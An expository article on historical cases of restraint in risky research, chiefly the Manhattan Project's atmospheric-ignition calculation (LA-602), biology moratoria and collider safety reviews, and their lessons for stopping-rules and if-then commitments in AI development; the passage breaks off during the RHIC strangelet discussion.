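# Precedents for stopping work at the edge of understood physics and biology, and what they show about halting advanced AI

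## What does it mean to stop work whose dangers cannot be fully worked out?

Restraint in research means delaying, limiting or giving up work because of the harm it might do, and it is unusual. Scientists and engineers mostly learn what a new technology does by building a small version, watching how it fails and correcting it. That method does not work when the first failure could be very large or impossible to undo. Since 1942 researchers have met several such cases, from a bomb that might set fire to the air to a virus that might escape from the laboratory that altered it. They sometimes stopped, but more often they did a calculation, set a limit and carried on. People who want a way to halt advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before it does great harm now look to these cases, which differ so much that it helps to draw a few distinctions first.

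### What people can know beforehand

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed across many similar instances, either from calculation or from records. He used "uncertainty" for situations where nobody can collect such a group of instances, usually because the case is close to unique. An insurer can use records of past house fires to price a policy, but the scientists planning the first atomic test had no earlier tests to consult.

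In a third condition, nobody has thought of the hazard at all. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's study of a century of environmental and health hazards, calls this ignorance and gives an example of each condition.

Asbestos is a hazard with known odds. Since about 1965 regulators have known which diseases it causes and how likely exposure is to cause them, so the sensible response is to cut exposure, and the remaining disputes are mostly about cost. Antibiotics in animal feed are a named hazard with unknown odds. From 1969 scientists could say that bacteria that infect people might become resistant to the drugs, but they could not say how probable this was. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were an unnamed hazard until 1974. Before then they seemed inert and harmless, and nobody had asked whether they might damage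 the ozone layer.

These labels describe what people know about a substance at a given date, not the substance itself. The same table lists the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, under ignorance before 1959 and under known risk from 1965.

The European Environment Agency suggests some ways to guard against hazards that nobody has named, difficult as that seems. Some general properties make surprises worse, such as a chemical's tendency to persist or to build up in living tissue, and regulators can treat those properties as warnings before anyone has identified a specific harm. They can also monitor for a long time and avoid depending on a single technology.

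Experts are often tempted to treat dangers that cannot be fully worked out as risks with known odds. Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, argues that governments press scientific advisers for one definitive answer, and that advisers respond by expressing what they do not know as a measurable probability. Stirling points out that in the ozone case, the early signs came from dissenters, and no formal assessment listed the harm as a possible risk. Knight had noticed that individuals do something similar when they express an opinion as a number of successes in a number of trials, and then feel about it as they would about any other probability.

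In nearly all the well-known cases of scientific restraint, as with the antibiotics, someone had identified the hazard but nobody could reliably estimate how likely it was. A current example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a dispute over whether they might be impossible to make, possible but harmless, or capable of ending all life on Earth.

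### The forms restraint takes

A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined class of work, usually temporary and often voluntary. Unlike a ban, which is meant to last, it allows time to study the risks or negotiate, according to SRM360, which covers proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The people who declare a voluntary moratorium can also end it. A University of Nottingham blog post gives the example of British insurers, who promised not to use genetic test results but could withdraw the promise at any time.

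Governments can also halt work by withholding money, though a funding pause does not stop work funded privately or from abroad. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or enhanced properties. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal agencies released no new grants for the work and told their contractors to stop. Agency heads could exempt projects that they judged urgent for public health or national security. The government asked scientists with other funding to stop as well, but did not require it.

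Bounded work continues, but only within a stated limit, such as a maximum mass of uranium or a level of containment (the physical or biological barriers that keep an organism inside the laboratory or unable to live outside it). A safety margin is the distance people leave between such a limit and the point where they calculate that danger begins. For example, a lift marked "eight persons" can carry more than eight. The spare strength allows for worn cables, heavy passengers and mistakes in the engineer's calculations.

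Abandonment means giving the work up for good. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) points to a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built, even though many at the time thought they were inevitable.

Finally, researchers may finish the work and withhold the results. In January 2012, when influenza researchers paused experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus more contagious, two manuscripts were already written. Popular Science's *A New Moratorium on Research Into Engineered Avian Flu* reported that they would stay unpublished for now, while *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) reported that the journals planned to print them with details removed. Withholding publication restrains readers more than experimenters, since the knowledge already exists and can leak. This approach has a poor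 record in nuclear physics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites two historical studies. One found that the physicist Leó Szilárd had at best limited or ambiguous success in urging colleagues to keep fission research secret, and the other described how Soviet spies got past the security of the wartime bomb project.

### How a halt begins and ends

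A halt that others can rely on needs a stopping rule and a restart condition. A stopping rule is a condition, stated in advance, under which work must halt. A restart condition is what somebody must show or build before work may resume. Crane operators use a wind gauge for both, stopping lifts above a certain wind speed and resuming when the wind drops below it.

Researchers at the edge of a field can seldom measure how dangerous their work is. The biologists who paused work in 1974 and in 2012 stopped because something alarmed them, not because an experiment had crossed a preset limit, and they then had to decide what they were waiting for. The geneticists of the 1970s were waiting for safety guidelines, which made a clear restart condition because anyone could see whether the guidelines existed. The influenza researchers of 2012 announced a 60-day pause so that experts could discuss how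 to proceed, but that period would end whether or not anyone had learned anything. *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, in The Scientist, recounts that the halt lasted a year.

Some halts set no condition for resuming work. The biologist Kevin Esvelt told Ornes that work towards mirror life should pause, perhaps indefinitely. That may be right if no experiment could make the organisms safe to build, but it is in effect a ban, and people who hope to resume have no test to pass.

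A stopping rule written early can still fail to stop work. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block action, as it has in climate negotiations. A stopping rule therefore needs someone with the authority to decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

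### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each episode. The first is what people knew at the time, leaving out whatever they learned later, because hindsight distorts the answer. The answer should also record how much evidence they thought a halt required. The European Environment Agency contrasts "reasonable grounds for concern" with the criminal court's "beyond reasonable doubt", and treats the choice between these standards as political because it affects how much harm results from being wrong and determines who bears it.

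A halt can stop much less work than its name suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US funding pause of 2014 affected only a small part of federal research.

The dangers that decision-makers can see depend on their expertise. In 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met and chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for public funding. One participant recalled to Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was present.

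The fourth question is what ended the halt. It might have ended because of new evidence, a new safeguard, an expired deadline or impatience, but only the first two would show that the danger had shrunk.

Another question is whether the fear was later tested. If the work resumed and went on for decades without the harm, that is evidence against the fear, though weaker evidence if safeguards that came out of the halt prevented the harm. If the work stayed stopped, there may be no evidence at all. For example, predictions about how mirror bacteria would fare in a human body are hard to check without making the bacteria.

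### The episodes

- 1942–1946: physicists on the US bomb project calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. A calculation made while work went on.
- From the 1940s: nuclear laboratories limited how near their material could come to criticality, the state in which a chain reaction just sustains itself. Bounded work with a safety margin.
- 1974–1976: biologists held off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. A true halt.
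- 1999–2008: physicists reviewed whether new particle colliders in the United States and at CERN, near Geneva, could produce something that would destroy the Earth. Calculations made while work went on.
- 2012–2013: influenza researchers suspended work on making H5N1 more transmissible. A true halt.
- 2014–2017: the US government withheld money from some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. A true halt, for those who depended on the money.
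- From 2019: AI developers held back or delayed particular systems. Mostly halts by single companies.
- From 2024: scientists called on everyone not to build mirror bacteria. A halt called in advance, since nobody can yet make them.
- 2025: a US presidential order again cut off federal money for gain-of-function research that it classed as dangerous. A funding pause.

All the halts that bound a whole field were in biology, and even there they are rare. Grady could find only one American precedent for the bird flu pause, the recombinant DNA moratorium. The physicists could use equations to estimate the danger before running the experiment. Biologists in 1974 had no theory for predicting how an altered bacterium would fare in the human gut, so they had less basis for reassurance.

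### If-then commitments and the hazards they miss

AI developers have tried to write their stopping rules in advance. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise that if it observes a specified capability in an AI system (the trigger), it will apply specified safeguards or halt. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through the example of a model that can advise a malicious novice well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must then ensure that determined users cannot get such advice from the model and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. Until it can do both, it must not deploy or even store the model. The approach is appealing because people can agree to the same promise whether they expect the capability next year or never.

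It has proved hard to tell when a trigger has been met. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers either saw early-warning alerts go off or could not rule out that further tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. Anthropic (2026), one of those developers, found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The problem is worse for hazards that nobody has identified, because they have no trigger at all.

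Karnofsky concedes as much, and allows that risks no one has thought of yet might prove more important than those now being studied. Current practice does little to find them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that none committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk; every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent on that point. Safety tests have the same gap. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) counted 33 that dealt with behaviour researchers anticipate but do not yet understand, and two that dealt with behaviour nobody has foreseen. Karnofsky argues that many dangers call for the same protection, so strong security around a model would probably help against a threat nobody has identified. That seems right for theft and misuse,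 but it is less clear how security would help if the system itself were dangerous in a way its developers had not imagined.

People turn to the precedents because they show researchers deciding what to do when they could not list everything that might go wrong. How well these precedents apply to AI is disputed. Critics cited by Hatz object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. Scientists have disagreed even about how alike two pauses within biology were. When bird flu researchers stopped work in 2012, Paul Berg, a leader of the 1970s moratorium, saw "an amazing similarity" between the two, but other scientists from that time did not, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Scientists Debate How To Conduct Bird Flu Research*.

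The precedents are meant to inform decisions about hazards that nobody has named, but in almost all of them somebody had named the hazard before anyone thought of stopping. The nuclear laboratories come closest to an exception. They allow for the errors they know about, then add a further safety margin below criticality for errors that nobody has identified.

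## How did physicists rule out igniting the atmosphere, and was the Trinity test ever held back?

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb asked whether its heat could start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. To find out, they compared how fast such a reaction would release energy with how fast the hot air would lose it. On every assumption they tried, the losses were larger, so the reaction would die out. Work on the bomb continued while they did these calculations. No known document or recollection mentions anyone delaying the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, because of this fear.

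### From Berkeley to Trinity

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would later direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb would work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) lists eight of them, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. According to the traditional account, they quickly agreed that the bomb would work and spent the rest of the meeting on a more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium nuclei. The hydrogen bomb they discussed would use the heat of a fission bomb to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a container of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

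That plan led to the fear of igniting the atmosphere. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled Teller coming into the office one day and asking what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. If the bomb could ignite deuterium, perhaps it could also make nitrogen nuclei collide and turn into oxygen and carbon, which would release a great deal of energy.

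Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and went to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Oppenheimer took the train from Berkeley, and Compton drove him to a lakeside holiday home in Michigan, where they discussed the problem. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* has him leaving from Los Alamos in July 1943, but Bethe also put the episode in 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory existed.

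Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react and found it "incredibly unlikely". Bethe said that Teller soon agreed, as did Oppenheimer when he returned from Michigan. In an earlier interview, quoted in Nautilus, Bethe said he had never believed in the danger and would not have bothered to make the trip in Oppenheimer's place.

The scare did not reduce the group's interest in fusion. Chadwick and colleagues found that the Berkeley meeting ended in surprising optimism about the hydrogen bomb, with a method that the participants thought "can be guaranteed to work". The bomb took another ten years. The physicists who judged the air safe had therefore been badly wrong about a closely related question, but their mistake was reassuring, because they had chosen deuterium as the material that seemed easiest to ignite. If deuterium was hard to ignite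 on purpose, nitrogen would be far harder to ignite by accident.

Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the problem in 1943. It was never published, and only references to it are known, so nobody can check exactly what argument the project relied on before the test. The best substitute is the laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), which records that the physicists gave the question "the most careful attention" early in the project. They identified nitrogen as the most likely fuel and assumed that its nuclei reacted as often, and released as much energy, as theory allowed.

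They then considered air at a temperature of three million electronvolts (3 MeV). Physicists often express very high temperatures as energies, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees. Even at 3 MeV, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. They estimated that 3 MeV was about 100 times the temperature at which deuterium would ignite, and even further above anything a fission bomb would reach.

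By July 1945 the idea of igniting the atmosphere had become a joke. Just before the Trinity test Enrico Fermi, one of the project's leading physicists, offered to take bets on whether the bomb would do it, which Bethe understood as a way to relieve the tension. James Conant, a chemist who advised the general in charge of the project, had expected a quick flash. When the light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, as they had been joking minutes earlier. Bethe remembered worrying instead that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

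The timetable also left little room for a pause. Hawkins and colleagues describe a laboratory that expected to wait about two years for enough uranium or plutonium, and that counted every month of delay after that as a loss to the war. There is no sign that anyone proposed waiting until an experiment could settle the nitrogen question, and any such proposal would have had to overcome that pressure.

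The fear did not stop the German bomb project either, although a well-known anecdote suggests that it might have. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with certainty, and getting no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was not pleased at the thought of ruling a planet that might turn into a glowing star. But Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, attributes Germany's retreat from the bomb mainly to logistics, and Nautilus attributes it to German scientists' doubts that they could deliver one in time to affect the war.

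### The calculation in LA-602

The fullest surviving version of the argument is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (usually called LA-602), which Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote at Los Alamos. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so it cannot have been the basis for clearing the test, though its reasoning is probably similar to that of earlier work.

The physicists reasoned that a reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy to its surroundings. They called the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the region cools and the reaction dies out. Wherever a quantity was uncertain, their rule was to exaggerate the danger.

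They chose nitrogen as the fuel because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen or argon, so they can release more energy. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the combined nucleus can break apart in several ways. The most energetic one they considered likely produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 MeV. Another produces oxygen and carbon and releases only about 10.5 MeV. They assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV.

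They also needed to know how often colliding nuclei would react. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Nobody had measured the cross section for two nitrogen nuclei, so they used 2 barns, roughly the area within which the nuclei would touch. This amounts to assuming that every pair that touches will fuse.

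One version of the calculation applied the 2 barns at all energies. This was a deliberately extreme assumption, because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so slow ones seldom get close enough to touch. A second version allowed for the repulsion at lower energies, and included the small chance that a nucleus would get through it by quantum tunnelling.

With these assumptions the energy gain takes one line to calculate. For each nitrogen nucleus it is

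gain = ½ × N × σ × v × 17.7 MeV,

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section and v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, v is about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, or 6 per cent of the speed of light, and each nucleus gains about 1.3 million MeV per second. That sounds enormous, but the losses at such temperatures are enormous too.

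Most of the energy loss comes from electrons. The products of fusion collide with other nuclei and heat them, and the hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons. When a fast electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off an X-ray. Physicists call this bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". The surrounding air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry their energy away.

To find how hot the electrons would get, the physicists calculated the temperature at which electrons would radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supplied it. They again chose to overestimate the danger, by assuming that all the fusion energy went first to the nuclei, where it could cause more fusion, and only then to the electrons.

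A larger fireball might trap its own radiation, but physicists argued that this would not keep the reaction going, because filling a volume with radiation at such temperatures takes far more energy than the nitrogen in it could release.

The safety factor depends heavily on temperature. In relatively cool air, electrical repulsion keeps nearly all the nuclei apart, and the energy losses are thousands of times greater than the gains. Yiu notes that even at 11 billion degrees, or about 1 MeV, fusion would return only a thousandth of the energy lost. As the air gets hotter, more nuclei overcome this repulsion and the safety factor falls, reaching its minimum of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, or well over 100 billion degrees. The authors called this the "only disquieting feature" of their result.

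A factor of 1.6 means that even there, the air would lose energy 60 per cent faster than it gained it. Since the gain is proportional to the cross section, the air would have gained energy faster than it lost it only if the true cross section were above about 3.2 barns, and the calculation already assumed that every touching pair of nuclei fused. But 1.6 is a thin margin for a calculation that depends on a guess. The authors recommended measuring the cross section, even though they doubted that anyone could reach such temperatures.

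They then found another way the fireball would lose energy. X-rays escape from a small fireball without hitting anything, but as it grows, many of them collide with hot electrons on the way out and, on average, gain energy from them. This is a form of Compton scattering, named after the same Arthur Compton whom Oppenheimer had visited. It cools the electrons further and grows more important as the fireball grows, so a reaction that somehow started would become harder to sustain as it spread. They expected the effect to matter within a distance that was small compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

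The physicists also checked other reactions. An explosion over the sea could throw up steam, which would add hydrogen to the air, so they considered hydrogen nuclei striking nitrogen. The reactions that released enough energy either needed a rare form of nitrogen or could not add much to the total. The neutrons and alpha particles released by the first round of fusion might also have reacted with fresh nitrogen, but experiments had measured those cross sections, which peaked at about an eighth of a barn, far below the 2 barns already assumed for nitrogen on nitrogen.

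### How large a bomb would it take?

The safety factor describes air that is already hot. A second part of the argument asks whether a bomb could heat enough air in the first place. An alpha particle travels some distance before it gives up its energy, and in a small ball of hot air it would escape and take the energy with it. LA-602 puts the smallest useful ball at 57 metres in radius, the distance that an alpha particle would typically travel in air that hot. The rest is arithmetic:

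| Quantity | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Volume of a sphere 57 metres in radius | 780,000 cubic metres |
| Nuclei in that much air | 4 × 10³¹ |
| Electrons in that much air | 3 × 10³² |
| Energy needed to heat it to 10 MeV | 7.5 × 10³² MeV |
| Energy from splitting every nucleus in 1 kg of bomb material | 5 × 10²⁶ MeV |
| Bomb material needed | 1.5 × 10⁶ kg, or 1,500 tonnes |

The energy figure is easy to check. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus carries 15 MeV on average, which comes to 6 × 10³² MeV for all the nuclei. The cooler electrons carry the rest of the energy. The total is equivalent to about 29,000 megatons of TNT.

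Trinity released energy equivalent to about 25 thousand tonnes of TNT, from the fission of less than 2 kilograms of plutonium. Even if all that energy had gone into heating that one sphere of air, it would have fallen short of the amount needed by a factor of about a million. Most of a fission bomb's energy leaves as radiation, and the authors thought that at most 1 per cent might be available to heat the nuclei. That raises the material needed to 150,000 tonnes and the shortfall to a factor of about 100 million.

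The authors were less comfortable about hydrogen bombs. Burning deuterium loses less of its energy as radiation than a fission bomb does, and by the official history's estimate it yields about five times as much energy per kilogram. Even so, the sphere would take about 300 tonnes of deuterium. As a liquid, that would fill well over 1,000 cubic metres, which agrees with how large the authors said a dangerous bomb would have to be.

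The size argument is weaker if the nitrogen turns into oxygen and carbon instead. Those nuclei carry more charge and stop sooner, so a sphere only 7 metres in radius might hold in their energy. Its volume is about 540 times smaller, so by the same arithmetic ignition would need less than three tonnes of bomb material, or about 50 megatons, if all the energy went into the air. But this reaction releases much less energy than the authors had assumed, which would raise the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 2.7. Trinity was still about 2,000 times too small if all its energy heated the nuclei, and about 200,000 times too small if only 1 per cent did.

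Trinity was far too small to ignite the atmosphere, whatever the cross section turned out to be. The safety case for much larger weapons would have to rely more on the claim that hot air loses energy faster than it gains it, and that claim depended on the cross section, which nobody had measured.

### What stayed uncertain

Wiescher and Langanke conclude that, without measured cross sections, nobody in 1945 could call ignition impossible. Bethe, however, told Horgan that he had been completely certain at Trinity and that it had never occurred to him during the test that the air might burn. They differ partly over what counts as knowledge. No experiment had ruled ignition out, but the argument from size did not depend on the missing measurements. The repulsion between charged nuclei, which keeps cool nitrogen from fusing, was among the best understood parts of physics.

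LA-602 ends less confidently than it begins. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and even less likely that it would spread without limit. But it allows for "the distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself. It also warns that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres could cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination of the air. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

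The official history was blunter about what physicists did not know. After declaring that "science and common sense" had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, it said that physicists had almost no real knowledge of what powered exploding stars. They generally believed that the energy came from gravity rather than nuclear reactions, and the history suggested that learning more would help show whether a planet could be destroyed. This amounted to admitting that the calculation covered only the reactions physicists had thought of. It provided little information about model error, the chance that the theory, assumptions or arithmetic were wrong.

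Teller made a similar admission, perhaps unintentionally, in a letter to Fermi in October 1945. He wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, and that the risk had been greater at Trinity because their conclusions then had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier risk look large. Still, his point about the evidence is sound, because Trinity gave physicists their first observation of a nuclear explosion in air, and it did not ignite the atmosphere.

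The sharpest objection from outside the project's nuclear physicists came from Percy Bridgman, an expert on matter at high pressure. In March 1946, as the United States prepared to test atomic bombs at sea, including one under water, he wrote to Bethe to ask whether such an explosion might start fusion in the water. Bridgman admitted he knew little nuclear physics and did not claim to have found a mistake. He argued that even the best mind lacks the imagination to foresee what may happen in new territory, and that to an outsider the case for taking "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked "exceedingly weak".

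Bridgman also worried, more practically, that if the public later learned that scientists had gambled with the planet on flimsy evidence, it might turn against science as a whole and suppress its freedom. The letter went to General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, but there is no clear sign that it changed the tests. It may have prompted LA-602, which appeared five months later, though the timing is the only evidence for that.

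Bethe answered the question in public the same month, in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020. He considered the reaction that joins two ordinary hydrogen nuclei, which helps to power the stars. Even at 20 million degrees, it would take several billion years, or about 10¹⁷ seconds, to use up a star's hydrogen, so it was too slow to be explosive by a factor of at least 10¹⁷. Nearly all the hydrogen in the sea is ordinary hydrogen, so this was a strong reply on the physics. It did not address Bridgman's other point, about who should be satisfied before anyone takes such a risk.

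### What the later tests found

Physicists made the missing measurement in the early 1950s, when the United States was already developing the hydrogen bomb. President Truman had announced the decision to develop it in January 1950. That August, a young physicist named Alex Zucker arrived at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to work with machines that had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. According to Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that housed the experiment, Zucker and a colleague first built a source of nitrogen atoms stripped of three electrons, so that electric and magnetic fields could accelerate them. The source was working by November.

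From the spring of 1951, Zucker spent about nine months designing and installing a 63-inch-wide particle accelerator inside one of the old machines' giant magnets. He and Harry Reynolds then used it to measure the nitrogen cross section, which they concluded was too small to make ignition a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke report that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the numbers.

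Some of the work was published openly. In *Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions*, Reynolds, Scott and Zucker (1953) bombarded targets with nitrogen ions of up to about 30 MeV for one to thirty minutes, then used a Geiger counter to detect the radioactive products. When a moving nucleus hits a stationary one of equal mass, only half of its kinetic energy is available for the reaction. A 30 MeV beam striking nitrogen therefore provides up to 15 MeV, which covers much of the range where the margin calculated in LA-602 was narrowest.

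These and related measurements confirmed that LA-602 had overestimated the danger, as intended. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than their size alone would suggest, so the true safety factor was higher than 1.6. Y-12's account credits the measurement with allowing hydrogen bombs to be used without fear for the atmosphere. That may overstate its role, since the government had committed to the weapon before the accelerator existed, and there is no evidence that any test was held back for the result.

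The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet device of about 50 megatons tested in 1961, did not ignite the atmosphere. It released roughly 2,000 times the energy of Trinity, but only about 1/600 of what LA-602's larger sphere would need. Its yield was close to the idealised figure for the smaller sphere, but that figure assumes that all the energy heats nitrogen nuclei, which no real bomb achieves. Ruling out ignition by larger bombs still depended on theory.

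Public interest revived in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, warned in the *Bulletin* that a nuclear explosion might set off the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the sea. Dudley wanted someone to repeat the old calculations on a modern computer. Bethe replied that ignition was impossible. Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, sent the government a similar answer, which Yiu quotes. Batzel argued that the oceans would not sustain fusion even if all their ordinary hydrogen were replaced by deuterium, because the pressure would be too low.

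In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves in plane atmospheres* (1979), the Livermore physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood studied what it would take for a wave of fusion to travel through a layer of gas or liquid, such as a planet's atmosphere or ocean. They considered waves in which the matter and its radiation reach similar temperatures, and waves in which the matter stays much hotter than the radiation. The second kind resembles the burning in LA-602, where radiation escapes instead of building up. They concluded that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation under any circumstances.

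They also calculated that a large enough explosion could ignite the sea if its share of deuterium were twenty times higher, at about one in 300 hydrogen atoms instead of one in 6,000. The explosion would have to be 20 million megatons, or 400,000 times the largest bomb ever exploded. Batzel also held that the real ocean would not ignite. But his claim that even an ocean of pure deuterium would not burn is hard to reconcile with this calculation, and it shows that an official reassurance can go further than the physics supports.

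LA-602 showed that a particular reaction fell short of sustaining itself under a set of pessimistic assumptions. Thirty-four years after Trinity, Weaver and Wood published an analysis of how much would have to change to reverse that answer. Their approach is more reassuring than a single safety factor because readers can see how large an error would have to be to matter.

### Was "three in a million" a stopping rule?

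In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to the article, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been calculated at more than about three in a million, a figure that is now part of the popular story. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", Buck wrote, so the work went on. If this were true, the project would have had a stopping rule.

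Later accounts have reported the number inconsistently. Dudley repeated it in 1975 as the probability that the scientists had calculated. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter than what Buck wrote. The number has also helped sustain the idea, now common in arguments about AI, that scientists tested the bomb without knowing whether it would end the world.

There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account. Nautilus notes that many of Compton's quotations in the article match passages in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, so he kept worrying after the physicists closest to the problem had stopped.

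LA-602 and the official history's summary of the wartime work both compare energy lost with energy gained, and neither gives a probability of ignition. Converting a safety factor of 1.6 or 60 into odds would also require an estimate of how likely the assumptions are to be wrong, and by how much. No record shows anyone at Los Alamos making that estimate. Bethe replied to Dudley that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". That fairly describes the result, but it is still reasonable to ask how likely the calculation is to contain a mistake.

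Compton and Oppenheimer may have agreed on some looser condition at the lake in 1942, but accounts differ. Wiescher and Langanke, drawing on Compton's memoir, write that the two concluded that further experiments were needed to confirm that the air was safe. If they made those experiments a condition of testing the bomb, the project did not meet it, because nobody measured the nitrogen reaction until Zucker and Reynolds did so at Oak Ridge. According to Nautilus, they decided to press on because Germany might build a bomb first, and to try to estimate the risk as they went, which would have set no condition for the test.

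It is also unclear who could have enforced a threshold. Compton was Oppenheimer's superior in the summer of 1942, but from 1943 Oppenheimer answered to Groves, who had overall authority over the work at Los Alamos. No known order from Groves mentions an acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere, and the figure of three in a million first appeared in print fourteen years after the test. On the present evidence, the figure was not a stopping rule. At most, Buck's article records how seriously Compton remembered taking the question.

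Secrecy helped the story spread, because for years outsiders could read Buck's article but not LA-602. The report stayed classified until 1973 according to Nautilus, or 1979 according to Wiescher and Langanke. Its conclusion had been available much earlier. Bethe explained in March 1946 why neither air nor water would explode, and in December 1961 Los Alamos distributed its official history, which summarized the nitrogen calculation.

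## How much can a safety calculation be trusted when the theory behind it may be wrong?

In 1999 physicists again had to work out whether an experiment could destroy the world. Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. That July a London newspaper ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". The laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the danger. CERN later commissioned safety reviews of its own Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which appeared in 2003 and 2008.

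All the reviews found the machines safe, and neither laboratory held back its collider over these fears. But critics, and sometimes the reviewers themselves, found gaps in the reasoning, and physicists needed new arguments to close them.

### What people feared

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for Marburger by Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues, considered three ways the collider might end the world. The first was that it might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. The second was that it might trigger vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a violent collision could tip a tiny region into a lower one, and that region would expand at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. The third was that the collider might produce a strangelet.

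Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contained many strange quarks, which are heavier. Nobody has found one. Strangelets would be dangerous only if strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, and those lumps had a negative electric charge, so that they attracted and absorbed ordinary nuclei. RHIC would also have to be able to make them.

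Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions was unlikely, especially the last. Strangelets would be cold and collisions at RHIC are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. They estimated from earlier experiments that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions, while RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

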